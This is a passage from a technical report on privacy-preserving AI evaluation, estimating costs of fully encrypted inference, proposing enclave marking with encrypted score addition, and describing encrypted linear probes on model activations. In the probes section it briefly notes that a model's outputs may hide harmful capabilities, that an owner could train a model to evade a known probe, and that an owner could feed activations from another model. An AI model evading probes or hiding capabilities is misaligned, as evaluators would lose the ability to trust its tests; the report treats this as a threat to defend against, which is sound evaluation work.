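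None of the language-model runs above used encrypted weights, so the slowdown from encrypting them is a guess. A factor of three seems optimistic but possible, because attention and bootstrapping already work on encrypted data and wouldn't change much. A factor of ten allows for algorithms that nobody has yet tuned for this purpose.

Storage may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. In Chen and colleagues' small image classifier, 55,000 encrypted weights took up 18.5 megabytes, or about 336 bytes each. At that rate, 8 billion encrypted weights take up 2.7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes unencrypted. Sending them takes six hours at 1 gigabit per second, but the owner only has to do this once per model and key. They don't fit into the 768 gigabytes of memory on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, so the server has to load them piece by piece. At the cards' connection speed of 63 gigabytes per second,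 one pass through the weights takes 43 seconds, so the server should use each piece for several questions before loading the next.

| Item | Layout B | Layout A |
|---|---|---|
| Key setup | minutes | minutes |
| Sending the questions | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sending the weights | none | 6 hours |
| Inference | 23.7 GPU-hours | 71–237 GPU-hours |
| Scoring | up to 0.7 GPU-hours | up to 0.7 GPU-hours |
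| Allowance for the joint key | 5 GPU-hours | 14–48 GPU-hours |
| Joint decryption | about a second | about a second |
| Total computation | 29 GPU-hours | 86–285 GPU-hours |
| Computing time on eight cards | 3.7 hours | 11–36 hours |
| Rent | $88 | $260–$860 |

If both parties run layout A to check the result, or the evaluator adds control tests in layout B, the computation doubles. Even then, paying staff to write the software and agree on the rules would probably cost far more than the hardware.

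### Long answers and large models

A model that writes its answer produces one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds per output token on eight RTX 4090 cards. In a later talk, they reported 15 seconds for the first token and one second for each token after that, on eight RTX 5090 cards. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes nearly nine minutes, and 1,000 such answers take six days. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before each answer, the 1,000 answers take almost four months.

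These figures are optimistic. The paper by Park and colleagues doesn't cover the choice of the next token, which also has to happen under encryption. *MOAI*'s method would add 2.5 seconds per token. The server also can't detect when the model has finished an answer, so it has to compute every answer to the maximum length.

Larger models are untested; the biggest in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey had 8 billion weights. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, a one-letter test of a model with a trillion weights would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, or $11,000, in layout B. In layout A it would cost $32,000 to $107,000, and the encrypted weights would fill 336 terabytes. Many large models reduce computation by running only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token. Under encryption the server can't determine which experts each token uses, so it would have to run them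 all.

### Marking in an enclave, adding under encryption

Using encryption only for the scores would take much less computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) suggests this for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant proposals. The model would run in a secure enclave, and FHE or multiparty computation would handle sensitive steps such as adding up scores. A model test could use the same approach.

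1. The owner and the evaluator make a joint key and give the enclave only the public part.
2. The enclave checks the model's answer to each question and encrypts the mark, 1 or 0, under the joint key.
3. A server outside the enclave adds up the encrypted marks.
4. The two parties jointly decrypt the total.

If mark m_i has the ciphertext (a_i, b_i) with noise e_i, the server adds all the first parts and all the second parts. Decryption of the sum gives

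Σb_i − (Σa_i)·s = Δ·Σm_i + Σe_i.

This is the total score plus the total noise. The server never multiplies or rotates anything, so the parties don't need an evaluation key or bootstrapping.

The parameters can be small too. Suppose the noise in a fresh ciphertext is at most 2^19. After 1,000 additions it is still below 2^29. If each party draws its flooding noise from [−2^69, 2^69], the statistical distance for the score is about 2^−41. The total noise stays below 2^71, so Δ = 2^72 is enough, and a score up to 1,000 needs another 10 bits. The modulus is therefore 82 bits long, and polynomials with 4,096 coefficients give the usual 128-bit security at that size. Each encrypted mark takes 84 kilobytes, so all 1,000 take 84 megabytes, which a laptop can add up in well under a second. The model runs at close to its normal speed. At the 0.05 seconds per item that Rajore and colleagues measured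 in an enclave, the 1,000 questions take 50 seconds.

The joint key protects the marks once they leave the enclave. The cloud operator can't read them, and neither party can see the score early or look up individual marks without the other's help. But the enclave still has to protect the weights and the questions, and to protect the marking from tampering. Someone who breaks into it during the test can copy the weights and questions or encrypt a 1 for every answer. The enclave's signed statement can show that the approved software ran on the approved inputs but, as Bicakci stresses, not that the software made good judgements.

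In a simpler design, an enclave that has seen every mark adds them up itself and encrypts only the total, or holds the total until both parties approve its release. Adding the marks outside the enclave achieves little when there is only one enclave, but it is useful when the marks come from several places. For example, five institutes could each test the model in a separate enclave and publish only the combined score, so that nobody learns how the model did on any one institute's questions. An owner and an evaluator could also split a test between enclaves from two chip makers. A flaw in one maker's product would then expose only half of the questions, although it would still expose the whole model.

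The strongest argument for the hybrid is that it works with models of any size and with long answers. The enclave can also run a second model to grade essays. Two parties who already accept enclaves can add joint control over the release at almost no extra cost. A party that rejects enclaves gains nothing important, because its main secret is still inside one.

Bicakci excludes fully encrypted inference from near-term plans, calling it impractical by several orders of magnitude. That is still true for long answers from a large model, but the newer timings suggest that encrypted inference is affordable for one-letter answers from an 8-billion-weight model.

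### Probes and small classifiers

Full encryption is easiest to justify when the model or the tool testing it is small. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Tlaie and Farrell argue that outside evaluators need access to these activations because a model's outputs may not reveal its harmful capabilities. Their examples include probes that measure how often a model makes things up.

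An evaluator may want to keep its probe secret because the model's owner could otherwise train the model to evade it. A simple linear probe multiplies each of 4,096 activations by a weight and adds up the results. The evaluator can encrypt all the weights in one ciphertext. The owner runs its model as usual, multiplies the encrypted weights by the activations, and adds up the products with 12 rotations. At the 24 milliseconds per rotation that Chen and colleagues measured on a laptop, this takes about 0.3 seconds per prompt, or five minutes for 1,000 prompts.

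This arrangement protects the probe but not the test questions, because the owner sees the prompts. The owner could also supply activations from another model. The parties shouldn't release the raw scores, because 4,097 of them would give the owner enough equations to solve for the whole probe. Releasing only the number of prompts the probe flagged is safer, but it requires an encrypted comparison for each prompt.

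Small classifiers can also run with everything encrypted. At the speed of Chen et al.'s image classifier, 1,000 images would take half an hour on one processor thread. A text classifier the size of BERT-Base, an older language model with about 110 million weights, is still feasible if its weights stay unencrypted. You et al. ran one on a single H100 in 15 seconds per text, or about four GPU-hours for 1,000 texts.

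Between these extremes, an owner could encrypt only the layers it most wants to hide. *Felid* (2026) describes a way to multiply encrypted data by encrypted weights in a classifier's final layers, which would suit an owner that has added a secret classifier to a public model. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with OpenFHE's threshold CKKS and encrypted only some of the layers. In one case, encrypting a single layer made training about four times faster than encrypting them all, and reduced leakage about whose data the network had trained on by a factor of 17.8 compared with no encryption. But they were protecting the training data. An owner that wants to protect the weights themselves reveals every layer it leaves unencrypted, unless those layers stay on its own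 machines.
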